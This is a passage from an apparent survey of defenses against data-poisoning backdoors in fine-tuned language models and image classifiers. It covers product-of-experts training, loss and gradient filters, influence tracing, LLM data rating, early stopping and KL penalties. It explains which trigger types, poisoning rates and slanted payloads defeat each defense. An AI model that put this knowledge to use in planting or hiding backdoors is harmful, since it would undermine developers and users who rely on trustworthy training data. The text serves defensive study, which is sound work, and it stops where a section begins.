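Denoising mainly improves clean accuracy. With a word trigger on OffensEval, the plain product reached 81.7%, and the four denoised versions reached 83.9 to 85.1%. The effect on ASR is less consistent. For the syntactic trigger on SST-2, reweighting cut the plain product's ASR from 29.1% to 14.7%, while symmetric cross-entropy raised it slightly to 30.5%. On AG News, label smoothing eliminated the syntactic backdoor, and reweighting did slightly worse than no denoising. A developer would have to pick one of the four without knowing which works best against the attack.

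### Choosing settings without clean data

Liu and colleagues choose the settings with a pseudo development set, which they extract from the poisoned training set and use in place of trusted test data. After a training run, they collect the examples whose given label has a probability near 1.0 under the partner but below 0.2 under the main model. Most of these should be poisoned, so they form the suspicious set. Examples with the opposite pattern form a pseudo-clean set. With good settings, the main model predicts the given labels in the pseudo-clean set but not those in the suspicious set.

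This check is partly circular. In a two-class task, a main model that gives a label a probability below 0.2 has already rejected it, so a developer who rebuilds the suspicious set after each run will see perfect rejection every time. And if the partner missed the trigger, the poisoned examples never enter the set. Graf, Liu and Chen (2024), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, describe how, when the data contain several triggers and the partner catches only one, the set contains only that one and the defense looks better than it is. They also check what share of the training data is in the suspicious set, since a low share compared with other settings suggests that the partner has missed something.

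DPoE does little harm on clean data. When Liu and colleagues trained on unpoisoned data, its R-Drop version scored 0.6 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on SST-2, 1.6 points higher on OffensEval and 0.1 points lower on AG News.

### Results on three classification tasks

The main experiments used BERT-base. The mixed attack gives each poisoned example one of three triggers: a rare word, a sentence or a syntactic form. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on SST-2. BKI removes training examples that contain suspected trigger words. STRIP and RAP flag inputs whose predicted label barely changes when the text is altered.

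| Defense | Word | Sentence | Syntax | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 99.8% | 95.8% | 96.8% |
| ONION | 18.8% | 92.8% | 93.3% | 69.5% |
| BKI | 13.9% | 99.9% | 94.4% | 61.2% |
| STRIP | 18.8% | 97.5% | 95.9% | 62.2% |
| RAP | 19.1% | 78.2% | 50.5% | 49.6% |
| Product without denoising | 10.0% | 18.2% | 29.1% | 28.4% |
| DPoE with R-Drop | 6.1% | 12.6% | 23.0% | 12.7% |

All four of DPoE's attack success rates are lower than that of a classifier trained on clean data, and its accuracy stayed within a point of the undefended model's. The other defenses mostly search for odd words or unusually stable predictions, which explains why they do well only against the rare-word trigger.

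On OffensEval, the R-Drop version reduced ASR to between 5.0% and 7.6%, about the level of a clean model. On AG News, it brought the word and sentence triggers below 1% but left the syntactic trigger at 11.3% and the mixture at 10.1%, compared with 5.2% and 2.1% for a clean model. Some of those backdoors probably survived. Liu and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B as a classifier on SST-2 and OffensEval. In every case, ASR fell from above 91% to between 0% and 20%, and accuracy dropped by up to 3.5 points.

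All of these attacks flip labels and poison at least 5% of the data. Liu and colleagues also tested higher poisoning rates, and DPoE kept its accuracy better than ONION and RAP. But higher rates make the backdoor easier for the partner model to learn, as they do for the honeypot, so these tests show little about attacks with a few dozen poisoned examples.

Graf and colleagues, two of whom also worked on DPoE, later reimplemented it and got much less stable results. With the same BERT model, denoising method and 20% poisoning rate, they measured an ASR of 90.6% for the syntactic trigger on SST-2, compared with 23.0% originally. The ASR for the mixed attack rose from 12.7% to 34.6%, while the word and sentence figures were close to the originals. The most likely cause is a difference in settings. If so, even researchers who know the method well can miss a working setting, and a developer who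 relies on the pseudo development set could too.

### Several partners for several triggers

A single weak partner may not learn a rare word and a writing style equally well. Graf and colleagues therefore use four weak partners and a small gating network that sets each partner's weight for each input. Their method, nested product of experts, replaces log b in the combined prediction with the gated mixture of the partners' log-probabilities.

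Before the main training, each partner is trained to detect one type of trigger. The defender takes a small set of clean examples, inserts triggers of its own choice into some of them and trains the partner to tell the two groups apart. Unlike DPoE, this requires trusted data and a list of trigger types to expect. Graf and colleagues tested on SST-2, OffensEval and TREC, a dataset of questions in six categories. The table shows the harder cases, and the DPoE results come from their own reimplementation. The mixture of four types adds a style trigger to the other three.

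| Dataset | Trigger | No defense | DPoE | Nested | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Syntax | 95.6% | 90.6% | 40.0% | 27.2% |
| SST-2 | Style | 86.4% | 85.1% | 61.3% | 17.4% |
| SST-2 | Four types | 90.0% | 53.7% | 44.7% | 16.8% |
| OffensEval | Style | 84.1% | 82.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| OffensEval | Four types | 90.8% | 51.1% | 43.6% | 1.0% |
| TREC | Syntax | 100% | 87.2% | 4.2% | 3.9% |
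| TREC | Style | 59.6% | 58.1% | 28.8% | 2.0% |
| TREC | Four types | 86.2% | 85.2% | 10.8% | 6.4% |

The nested method is better than DPoE throughout this table, and DPoE with one partner has almost no effect on style triggers. But the nested method still leaves much of the backdoor in five of the eight cases. On OffensEval, CUBE, a defense that clusters the examples and removes suspicious groups, brought the mixture of four types down to 9.6%, compared with 43.6% for the nested method.

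The practice stage also has unpredictable effects. Removing it lowered the syntactic trigger's attack success rate from 40.0% to 12.9% on SST-2 but raised it from 4.2% to 99.8% on TREC. Graf and colleagues suggest that what a partner learns from the defender's triggers sometimes transfers poorly to the attacker's. They say the method's main limitation is its large number of settings.

### Decoy branches in image classifiers

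In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) move the weak partner into the network as a short branch that runs from the input straight to the final classifier, parallel to the main network. The developer removes the branch after training. They tested the method only on image classifiers, both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

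The final prediction is a weighted average of the two branches' probabilities. In the first few passes over the data, the short branch learns the trigger faster than the main network does, but without further measures the main network eventually learns the backdoor too. Zhu and colleagues therefore add four loss terms. Two push the branches toward different internal features and different predictions. A third keeps the short branch on the course it took in the previous pass, and the fourth keeps each branch away from the features the other had learned by then. In tests with five attacks on the image dataset CIFAR-10, the average ASR was 0.5% with all four terms and between 30% and 89% when they removed any one.

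The weights in the average depend on entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. The less certain branch gets the larger weight and so learns more from the example. This lets the main network learn easy clean images that the short branch learned first. With fixed equal weights, only the short branch learned those images, and accuracy was 82%, compared with 90% for the full method.

With ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, the method reduced the average ASR of ten attacks, four of them clean-label, from 94.5% to 0.4%, while accuracy fell by about one point. Three adaptive attacks had ASRs of at most 1.9%. On a smaller network, training took about a quarter longer than usual. The defense can depend heavily on the size of the branch. WaNet, an attack that warps the image slightly, had an ASR of 1.3% with the standard two-block branch but above 80% with one block or three.

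Language models may be easier to defend in one respect, because they are fine-tuned from a pretrained model. Zhu and colleagues argue that such a model already represents clean inputs well, so poisoned examples are distinct from clean ones from the start, whereas training from scratch mixes the two. When they fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on poisoned images, even a one-block branch kept the attack success rate below 3%.

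### From labels to generated text

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that generative tasks would require "non-trivial adaption" of DPoE. The most direct change would be to form the product at every token, over the whole vocabulary:

p̂(v) ∝ p(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) · b(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)^β

Here v is a candidate for the next token, x is the instruction and y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the answer's tokens so far. The partner would have to be a small language model. As with a honeypot applied token by token, the main model would then learn little from the harmless tokens that the partner predicts easily, though it must later produce them without the partner. Pretraining has already taught the main model ordinary grammar, but it could fail to learn a new format or the standard wording of a specialized field.

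Long answers create a subtler problem because each model is trained to predict the next token from the correct previous ones. Once the first few words of a poisoned answer have set a hostile tone, the partner can predict later words from them without using the trigger. Only the few tokens where the answer turns hostile depend on the trigger, so the defense needs the partner to be confident about those. In classification, all the poisoned examples share one target label, but a slanted answer can begin in hundreds of ways, and a shallow partner may never become confident about any of them. The main model then learns from the poison at nearly full strength.

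Taking the product over whole answers would avoid these token-level problems, but rescaling the probabilities would require summing them over every possible answer, which is feasible only when there are few. *Look to the Right* (2022) applies the product to question answering in which the model marks the first and last relevant words in a passage, so it can form one product over start positions and another over end positions. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) applies it to reward models, which score complete answers. It trains a main model with 7 billion parameters alongside a partner with 560 million, whose learning rate is typically three times as high, so that the partner absorbs the tendency to prefer long answers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and Zhu, 2025) uses a small model to fit the relation between length and reward, then corrects for it.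 However, the designers of both reward-model methods knew about the length bias in advance, and neither project tested a backdoor.

No published work appears to have trained a text generator in a DPoE-style product of experts and tested it against a triggered backdoor. Products of experts are still used for classification, as in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026). The closest attempt on generative models is *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026). Its method first runs ordinary LoRA fine-tuning and uses the resulting weights to identify an unwanted factor that the data have tied to the task. It then removes this association but keeps the factor, which the model may need for legitimate purposes. The experiments used insecure code, bad medical advice and politically slanted financial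 advice, all of which change the model's behavior on unrelated topics without any trigger. A backdoor present in 0.1% of the examples might change the weights too little for this method to detect.

Other researchers have made part of a language model absorb unwanted material, much as removable adapters can absorb a trait. *Gradient Routing* (2024) trained a 28-million-parameter model so that labeled unwanted examples updated only a chosen set of weights, which the developer then deleted. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found that once labeled examples had begun training the chosen weights, unlabeled examples of the same kind mostly updated those weights too. A defender against backdoors could use this effect, but would first need some labeled examples of the poison.

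Backdoors in generative models may also be too complex for a weak partner to absorb. *ToxScreen* (2026) tried to remove backdoors by pruning, on the theory that they occupy a small part of the network. But a sentiment backdoor was at least as widely distributed as the model's general abilities, and it sometimes grew stronger as pruning damaged the rest of the model. This is only indirect evidence against absorption, since a small model could still learn a rule that a large model stores in many places.

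Comparing two models token by token can block a backdoor if one of them is clean. *CleanGen* (2024) does this during generation, replacing tokens to which the suspect model assigns a much higher probability than a reference model does. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) tested this defense on Llama 2 with 1% poison, and it cut the success rates of three attacks from 90% or more to zero with little effect on clean performance. The reference model was fine-tuned with LoRA on clean data for the same task, and a developer who has only untrusted data would not have such a model.

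## Filtering training examples by loss, gradient and quality

A developer can also try to find and delete the poisoned examples before the final training run. The simplest filters sort the training set by loss. In two well-known methods, Wan and colleagues delete the examples with the highest loss, whereas *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) treats the examples with the lowest loss as poison. Each choice suits the models its designers tested, because the loss on a poisoned example depends on what the model has already learned when the developer measures it.

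### When poison has a high loss and when it has a low one

In this example, a model labels film reviews as positive or negative. The dirty-label example is a hostile review that contains the trigger and is labeled positive. The clean-label example is a friendly review with the same trigger and label. A third review is sarcastic and correctly labeled negative, but the model takes its praise literally. The table gives illustrative losses for a model that has learned the task, the trigger or both.

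| Training example | Task only | Trigger only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label poison | 3.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Clean-label poison | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Hard but honest | 1.61 | 0.69 | 1.61 |
| Ordinary clean example | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.03 |

If the model has learned only the task, the dirty-label example has the highest loss, because the model gives its false label a low probability. If the model has learned only the trigger, it does no better than chance on clean reviews, and both kinds of poison have the lowest loss. Once it has learned both, the poison has about the same loss as ordinary clean data, and a filter that deletes high-loss examples removes the sarcastic review instead.

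Image classifiers trained from scratch tend to learn the trigger before the task, whereas pretrained language models tend to learn the task first. Li and colleagues trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. For six of nine attacks, the average loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes over the data, while the loss on clean images fell much more slowly. A honeypot uses the same low-loss signal in a language model by measuring loss with a classifier too shallow to learn the task well.

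A filter that removes high-loss examples can miss clean-label poison. Wan and colleagues expect their clean-label examples to have a high loss because they chose correctly labeled texts that a model misreads, but they tested the filter only on dirty-label poison. An attacker could instead choose plainly friendly texts, but would need more of them.

### Deleting the examples with the highest loss

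To test the filter, Wan and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model for two passes over data with 100 dirty-label examples. They computed the loss on every training example and deleted the 6.3% with the highest loss, which removed half of the poison. In a dataset of about 5,000 examples, that is roughly 50 poisoned and 270 clean examples. After they retrained the model on the rest, the attack success rate was 35.2%, compared with 92.8% without the filter. Validation accuracy fell by 3 points.

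The result depends heavily on when the developer measures the loss. Using losses measured before fine-tuning, the filter had to delete 22.4% of the data to remove half of the poison. Using losses measured after six passes, it had to delete 53.2%, which is slightly worse than deleting examples at random. A developer who doesn't know which examples are poisoned has no direct way to find the best time to measure.

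### Isolating the examples with the lowest loss

Deleting low-loss images early in training doesn't work well either. Some poisoned images still have a high loss at that point, and Li and colleagues note that several attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. Later in training, many clean images have a low loss too. Anti-backdoor learning therefore widens the loss gap between poisoned and clean images, then uses a few isolated images to undo the backdoor.

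For the first 20 of 100 passes, the model trains on the loss

L = sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

where ℓ is the ordinary loss on an example and γ is 0.5. Above γ, this is normal training. Below γ the sign flips, so the next step pushes the loss back up. Clean images stay near 0.5, while the loss on poisoned images falls fast enough to escape. The developer then isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss. For the remaining 80 passes, training lowers the loss on the other 99% and raises it on the isolated images.

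Most of the poisoned images stay in the training data, but they all link the same trigger to the same class, so unlearning that link on a few images can cancel the effect of the rest. On CIFAR-10, the method reduced the average success rate of ten attacks from 97.7% to 7.7% and raised accuracy by about one percentage point. Even with half of the images poisoned, four attacks succeeded 5 to 27% of the time.

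Unlearning worked better than deletion in these tests. When Li and colleagues isolated 20% of the images, deleted them and retrained the network from scratch, the attack succeeded 11% of the time. When they deleted the images but continued training the network that had already learned the backdoor, the rate stayed at 99%. Filtering after the first training run is therefore of little use unless the developer retrains from scratch or actively removes the backdoor.

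The method works only if most of the isolated examples are poisoned. If an attacker poisoned 50 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, at least 450 of the 500 isolated images would be clean, and the second stage would train the network to misclassify them. The problem arises even at higher poisoning rates on pretrained language models, as Tang and colleagues found with RoBERTa.

### Clustering gradients

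A gradient contains more information than a loss, because it gives the direction in which an example would change the model as well as the size of the error. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, use this to filter data for text generators. Their method, GraCeFul, runs before fine-tuning, so the developer doesn't have to choose a checkpoint. It has five steps:

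1. For each training example, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the output layer, the matrix that turns the model's last representation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For Llama-2-7B this gradient has about 131 million entries.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the matrix as a sum of wave patterns, and keep only the lowest-frequency 1/64 of the result.
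3. Compress what remains to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the examples differ most.
4. Group the examples into two clusters according to the angles between their 32-number summaries.
5. Delete the smaller cluster and fine-tune on the larger one.

The reason for the second step is not entirely clear. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that models learn backdoors faster than clean behavior at low frequencies, but that evidence concerns the function from inputs to outputs. In the gradient matrix, neighboring rows belong to tokens with adjacent vocabulary numbers, and those tokens may be unrelated.

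Wu and colleagues tested GraCeFul on four question-answering datasets, poisoning 10% of each. The triggers were rare tokens, a fixed sentence or a pair of words in different parts of the prompt. The poisoned answers were correct but ended with a fixed sentence inviting the user to click a link. Without a defense, the attacks succeeded on 82 to 99% of triggered questions. GraCeFul reduced this to zero for all twelve combinations of dataset and trigger, and accuracy fell by at most 2.4 points. CUBE, which clusters the model's internal representations instead of its gradients, also stopped every attack but lowered accuracy by about 9 points on WebQA, the hardest dataset. In the rare-token test on WebQA, about two thirds of the examples CUBE deleted were clean.

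On WebQA, GraCeFul missed 11 to 13% of the poisoned examples. The published percentages fit a total of 340 poisoned examples, so about 40 stayed in the training set without planting a working backdoor. This is consistent with other researchers' measurements, which put the number needed for a backdoor at about 50 or more, so a larger attack with the same miss rate could succeed.

GraCeFul probably detects the attacker's answer more than the trigger. It worked equally well with gradients from the last attention layer, but with gradients from the first, the attacks still succeeded 60 to 99% of the time. All the poisoned examples ended with the same sentence, which pushes the output layer in the same direction. If an attacker instead planted slanted answers about a politician, the answers would not share an ending, so their gradients might not form a separate cluster.

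### Scoring each gradient by itself

Clustering needs enough poison to form a group, and deleting the smaller cluster fails if most of the data is poisoned. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, avoid both problems by scoring each example separately. They start from the same output-layer gradient and compute its 16 largest singular values, σ₁ to σ₁₆, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its main directions. The score is a normalized entropy:

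H = − (1 / log 16) Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ = σⱼ / Σᵢ σᵢ

H is close to 0 if one direction dominates and close to 1 if all 16 matter equally. GradSentry deletes examples that score above a threshold, which it places in the valley between two peaks in the score distribution, or at about 0.7 if there are no clear peaks.

On the same four datasets, again with 10% poison, GradSentry found every poisoned example in 16 tests and reduced the attack success rate to zero. The triggers included a biblical style. Accuracy stayed close to that of the undefended model, although the filter deleted 8 to 10% of the clean examples on WebQA.

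Zhao and colleagues attribute the high entropy to poisoned examples training the model on both the normal task and the backdoor. Answer length could also explain part of it. Each answer token adds a matrix with one nonzero singular value to the gradient, so the gradient of an answer with r tokens has at most r nonzero singular values, and H cannot exceed log r / log 16. The maximum is 0.25 for a two-token answer, and no answer shorter than seven tokens can score above 0.7. Many answers in these datasets are just a name or a date, while the attacker's sentence makes the poisoned ones much longer. A dataset of long answers, or an attack that doesn't lengthen them, would be a harder test.

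### Tracing a bad output back to the data

Data attribution ranks training examples by how much they contributed to a particular output, usually with an influence function, which estimates from gradients how the model would change if an example were missing. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) uses influence to filter data for summarization models. After fine-tuning on the suspect data, it selects the 20% of examples with the largest influence and filters them again based on meaning. It then removes the effect of the suspected poison by gradient ascent, as anti-backdoor learning does.

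Influence estimates can fail badly on larger models. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on data with 5% poison, then tried to trace the backdoor with seven variants of existing methods. Only 4 to 8% of the 250 top-ranked examples were poison, about what random selection would give. The same methods often did much better at finding harmful examples that had no trigger. Li, Zhao and colleagues argue that the effect of one example is spread too thinly over billions of weights.

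The paper's own method, RepT, compares internal representations instead. For each training example, it takes the representation of the prompt's last token and the gradient that shows how the representation at the first answer token should change. It joins the two into one list of numbers and measures how similar that list is to one built the same way for the bad output. On all three models, more than 99% of the 250 top-ranked examples were poison.

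RepT needs a bad output to start from, so someone has to activate the backdoor first. It is well suited to an investigation after an incident, when the developer wants to clean the data and retrain, but much less useful for screening a dataset that nobody has reason to suspect.

Topic triggers are harder to trace. *f-INE* (2025) reports a test of its method on LIMA, a small instruction dataset, with poison that made answers about Joe Biden more negative. The method ranked training examples by their influence on answers about him, which a developer could do only after suspecting the topic. The top-ranked 20% of the data contained just over 60% of the poison, compared with 44% for LESS, an older method. Removing that 20% would therefore leave nearly 40% of the poison. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, so a filter that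 removes 60% of 500 poisoned examples may still leave enough for a backdoor.

### Counting words

Clean-label poison is hard to detect by loss, but it can leave a mark in simple word counts. The attacker has to put the trigger in many examples with the target label, and it seldom appears elsewhere. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, score every word w by

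LLR(w) = log [ P(w | target label) / P(w | other labels) ]

with both probabilities estimated from word counts in the training set. They take the words with the highest scores, such as the top 100, and insert each into examples with other labels. If a word makes the fine-tuned model switch most of them to the target label, it is probably a trigger. Since the defender doesn't know the target, the procedure tries each label in turn.

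In one test, they added the word "Seriously" to 5% of the positive reviews in SST-2 and fine-tuned FLAN-T5-small, an 80-million-parameter model. The trigger had the highest score, 2.71, and switched far more labels than the other top candidates. The next-highest score was 2.34, so the second step helps separate the trigger from words that happen to be common in positive reviews.

Dirty-label poison was harder to find this way. In another experiment, 20 dirty-label examples, made from 0.2% of the negative reviews, were enough for a 100% attack success rate. So few repetitions barely change the counts, and Raghuram and colleagues had to test more candidate words to find the trigger. They also had to test more when the attacker alternated between synonyms. The method requires a fixed set of labels and a trigger made of particular words, so it can't be used directly against a topic trigger in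 open-ended text.

### Asking a language model to rate the data

A language model can judge whether an answer is good without fixed labels. Yan and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of each example in the poisoned Alpaca dataset from 0 to 5, and kept only those above a threshold. They expected the poisoned examples to score low because their answers follow a hidden instruction that isn't in the prompt. The filter reduced the dataset from 52,002 examples to about 9,200. Before filtering, each version of the dataset contained 520 poisoned examples. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

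| Hidden instruction | Share of poison after filtering | Poisoned examples left |
|---|---|---|
| Negative about OpenAI | 0.03% | 3 |
| Insert a line of code | 0.07% | 6 |
| Positive about OpenAI | 0.13% | 12 |
| Negative about Biden | 0.15% | 14 |
| Negative about abortion | 0.70% | 64 |
| Positive about abortion | 0.90% | 83 |
| Positive about Biden | 1.14% | 106 |

In the first four cases, the attack had about as little effect after filtering as the hidden instruction had on a clean model. The filter was less successful in the other three. It kept about 20% of the poison that praised Biden and 18% of the clean data, so the poison became slightly more concentrated. A favorable answer about a politician can be accurate and well written, and the clean model already gave mostly favorable answers. The rating measures the quality of a single answer, so it can miss an attack that depends on a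 pattern across many answers. A stricter judge could look for slant or harm as well as errors, but it would still rate one example at a time.

### What happens to the clean data

Filters discard more clean examples for each poisoned one as poison becomes rarer. On WebQA, with a poisoning rate of 10%, GradSentry deleted 9% of the clean examples, or slightly less than one for each poisoned example. If it deleted the same share from a dataset of 52,000 examples with only 52 poisoned, it would discard about 4,700 clean examples, or 90 for each poisoned one.

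Filters are unlikely to delete clean examples evenly across topics and users. A high-loss filter removes whatever the model finds difficult, which can include dialect, sarcasm and specialist subjects. GraCeFul always deletes the smaller of two clusters, so on clean data it could remove a minority language or an unusual kind of task. As with the honeypot, average accuracy can hide the effect of these deletions. Precision and F1, the usual scores for a filter, count the clean examples it deletes but don't show which topics or users they came from.

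Deleting clean examples about a rare subject can also strengthen an attack on that subject. The original Alpaca data contained 131 clean Python examples. With poison in 0.5% of the data, Yan and colleagues found the attacker's line in 17.1% of the model's Python programs. This rose to 29.3% when they removed the clean Python examples, and fell to 1.2% when they added enough clean examples to make up 1% of the data. A filter that removes most of the clean examples on a subject but misses some of the poison could therefore be worse than no filter.

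## Early stopping and staying close to the base model

A developer who can't pick out the poisoned examples can still limit how much the model learns from the dataset as a whole. They can stop training early, after the model has learned the task but before it has learned the trigger, or penalize it for moving away from the base model, which the developer trusts. Both methods take little extra compute and don't require knowing the trigger, but they also limit what the model learns from clean examples.

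### Stopping between the task and the trigger

In *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), Zhu, Qin and colleagues describe two stages of fine-tuning on poisoned data. During moderate fitting, a pretrained model learns the patterns of the task, which most examples share. During overfitting, it also learns the trigger. They tried to keep RoBERTa-base in the moderate-fitting stage by making fewer passes over the data, lowering the learning rate, or limiting the model's capacity to change.

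To reduce capacity, they froze the model and computed all the weights of a small added module from a bottleneck of only a few numbers. Ordinary LoRA limits each weight matrix separately, and at normal settings it gave little protection. With a word trigger on SST-2, narrowing the bottleneck from 32 numbers to 4 lowered ASR from 97.2% to 8.1%, while accuracy fell by less than a point. Sentence and style triggers on the same dataset were harder to stop:

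| Training setting | Sentence ASR | Accuracy | Style ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten passes, usual learning rate | 100% | 94.8% | 86.2% | 94.2% |
| Ten passes, one-fortieth of that rate | 60.8% | 91.6% | 42.2% | 91.8% |
| Two passes | 87.0% | 93.0% | 72.2% | 94.0% |
| One pass | 35.2% | 90.8% | 61.8% | 93.8% |
| Bottleneck of one number | 42.2% | 92.8% | 60.9% | 91.4% |

A single pass worked best against the sentence trigger, and the lowest learning rate worked best against the style trigger. When Zhu and colleagues compare moderate fitting with other defenses, they use different settings for these two triggers, which a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't do. In the honeypot paper's comparison, which used the default settings from a public code library, moderate fitting worked well only against the word trigger, and the other three triggers still succeeded more than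 half the time.

Attacks also succeed more often when more of the training data is poisoned. With a bottleneck of one number, raising the poisoning rate from 2.5% to 12.5% increased the word trigger's attack success rate (ASR) only from 10% to 14%. The syntactic trigger's ASR rose from 42% at a poisoning rate of 10% to 66% at 20%.

Zhu and colleagues also ran an experiment without poisoned data, training one model to classify a mix of 6,920 film reviews and 464 news items. Narrowing the bottleneck from 32 numbers to one lowered accuracy on the reviews from 94.6% to 92.2%, but accuracy on the news fell from 95.4% to 71.2%. They present this as evidence that models generally learn common patterns before rare ones. It also shows a drawback of the defense, since the restriction hinders learning of rare legitimate tasks as well as rare triggers.

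### Why the trigger sometimes comes first

Anti-backdoor learning relies on the opposite order, in which the network learns the backdoor before the task. Its designers observed this in image networks trained from scratch. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining and the learning rate. They fine-tuned VGG16, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. With a small patch as the trigger and a low learning rate, the network learned the task within a few passes over the data, while the attack success rate (ASR) was still low.

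Pretraining doesn't guarantee that a model learns the task before the trigger. When the trigger was a pattern blended over the whole image, neither a lower learning rate nor fewer passes prevented the backdoor. The same happened in text with the syntactic trigger on AG News. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the syntactic rewriting changes news items so much that the trigger becomes easy to learn. A developer can see when the model has learned the task but not when it has learned the trigger, and so can't check whether there was a good time to stop training.

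An attacker can also shorten the safe period by supplying more poisoned examples. Training twice on 500 poisoned examples exposes the model to the trigger as many times as training ten times on 100. Souly and colleagues' tests with GPT-3.5 Turbo are consistent with this, since a lower learning rate raised the number of poisoned examples needed but didn't stop the attack.

### What early stopping costs

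Wan and colleagues measured the trade-off between attack success rate (ASR) and accuracy on their 3-billion-parameter model with 100 dirty-label examples. Stopping after two passes instead of ten reduced ASR from 92.8% to 21.4% and lowered validation accuracy by 4.5 points. Training for all ten passes at a tenth of the learning rate left a higher ASR, 29.9%, and lowered accuracy more, by 8 points. Their high-loss filter left a higher ASR than either method but reduced accuracy less.

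A loss of 4.5 points is a lot for a developer who probably isn't under attack. The right stopping point also depends on the model's size. Wan and colleagues found that ASR rose most between the third and sixth passes. They also found that larger models reached a given ASR in fewer passes, so a stopping point that is safe for a small model may be too late for a large one.

Choosing a smaller model is another way to limit capacity, but it is unreliable. When the attack made models classify texts as positive, 100 clean-label examples gave an ASR of 24.8% on a model with 770 million parameters, compared with 55.6% on the 3-billion-parameter model in the main experiment. But when the attack was meant to ruin the output on any task, the smallest model was more vulnerable. The trigger lowered its scores by 36.9 points and those of an 11-billion-parameter model by 25.0.

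### Early stopping against emergent misalignment

Much of the recent work on limiting what fine-tuning teaches a chat model concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, also misbehaves on unrelated topics. Unlike a backdoor, emergent misalignment needs no trigger, so findings about it apply only partly to backdoors.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models twice each on 5,400 examples of insecure code. Seven of the runs produced misalignment. In each of these, they looked for the last checkpoint at which the model was not significantly more misaligned than a counterpart trained on secure code. By then the models had learned 93% of the task on average, and at least 75% in every case. For DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, that checkpoint came after only 8 of 40 training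 steps in both runs. With GPT-4o, whose checkpoints they couldn't access, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all the task performance.

These results are only weak evidence that early stopping prevents backdoors. The models were being trained to write insecure code, and early stopping preserved most of that behavior while preventing its spread to other topics. The data also teach a backdoor directly, so early stopping may preserve it too. In addition, Schreiber and Goldstein could choose the checkpoint because they had 240 test prompts that revealed the misalignment, and a developer has no such test for a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

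It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from good timing and how much from learning less. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong run in which the model behaved better on other topics at the same or a lower training loss.

### Penalties that shrink every change

Instead of stopping early, a developer can train for as long as usual but add a penalty for moving away from the base model. The simplest version adds the squared distance between the new weights θ and the base weights θ₀:

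L(θ) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty for changing a weight doesn't depend on how many examples support the change, so it most strongly resists changes that few examples support. It therefore hinders learning a rare clean pattern as much as a rare trigger. This trade-off can be calculated exactly for ridge regression, a linear model with a similar penalty.

A more common choice is to compare what the two models predict. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Take a single context, meaning an instruction and the tokens of the answer so far. Let q(v) be the share of training examples in this context that continue with token v, p₀(v) the base model's probability for that token, and p(v) the new model's. The loss in this context is

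−Σᵥ q(v) log p(v) + λ Σᵥ p₀(v) log [p₀(v) / p(v)]

The part that contains only p₀ is a constant, so training minimizes

−Σᵥ [q(v) + λp₀(v)] log p(v)

This is ordinary cross-entropy with a different target, a mixture of the training data and the base model's predictions. The weights in the brackets add up to 1 + λ. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities are proportional to these weights, which gives

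p(v) = [q(v) + λp₀(v)] / (1 + λ)

Subtracting p₀(v) from both sides shows how far the model moves:

p(v) − p₀(v) = [q(v) − p₀(v)] / (1 + λ)

The penalty therefore shrinks all changes, wanted or unwanted, by the same factor in every context that the model is flexible enough to treat separately. A trigger creates such a context once the model can recognize it. The poisoning rate doesn't appear in the formula because the clean examples occur in other contexts and don't counteract the poisoned ones.

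Suppose a company wants every answer to begin with a fixed heading, which the base model produces 10% of the time. The answers in the clean examples all begin with this heading, and those in the poisoned examples all begin with an insult, which the base model produces 1% of the time. With λ = 1, the new model moves halfway toward the data in both cases. It uses the heading 55% of the time on ordinary inputs and the insult 50.5% of the time when the trigger appears. If the developer's software always picks the most likely opening, every ordinary input will get the heading and every input with the trigger will get the insult.

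With λ = 1.1, the heading has a probability of 52.9% and the insult 48.1%. The heading would still appear every time, while the insult would disappear if the base model strongly preferred one other opening. This value of λ separates the two only because the base model already used the heading more often than the insult. If the wanted behavior were as unfamiliar to the base model as the attacker's, no value of λ would separate them.

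Some methods use the divergence in the other direction, KL(new, base), as preference training does. This version more strongly penalizes the new model for giving probability to tokens that are nearly impossible under the base model, but it doesn't distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones either.

### Tests of KL penalties

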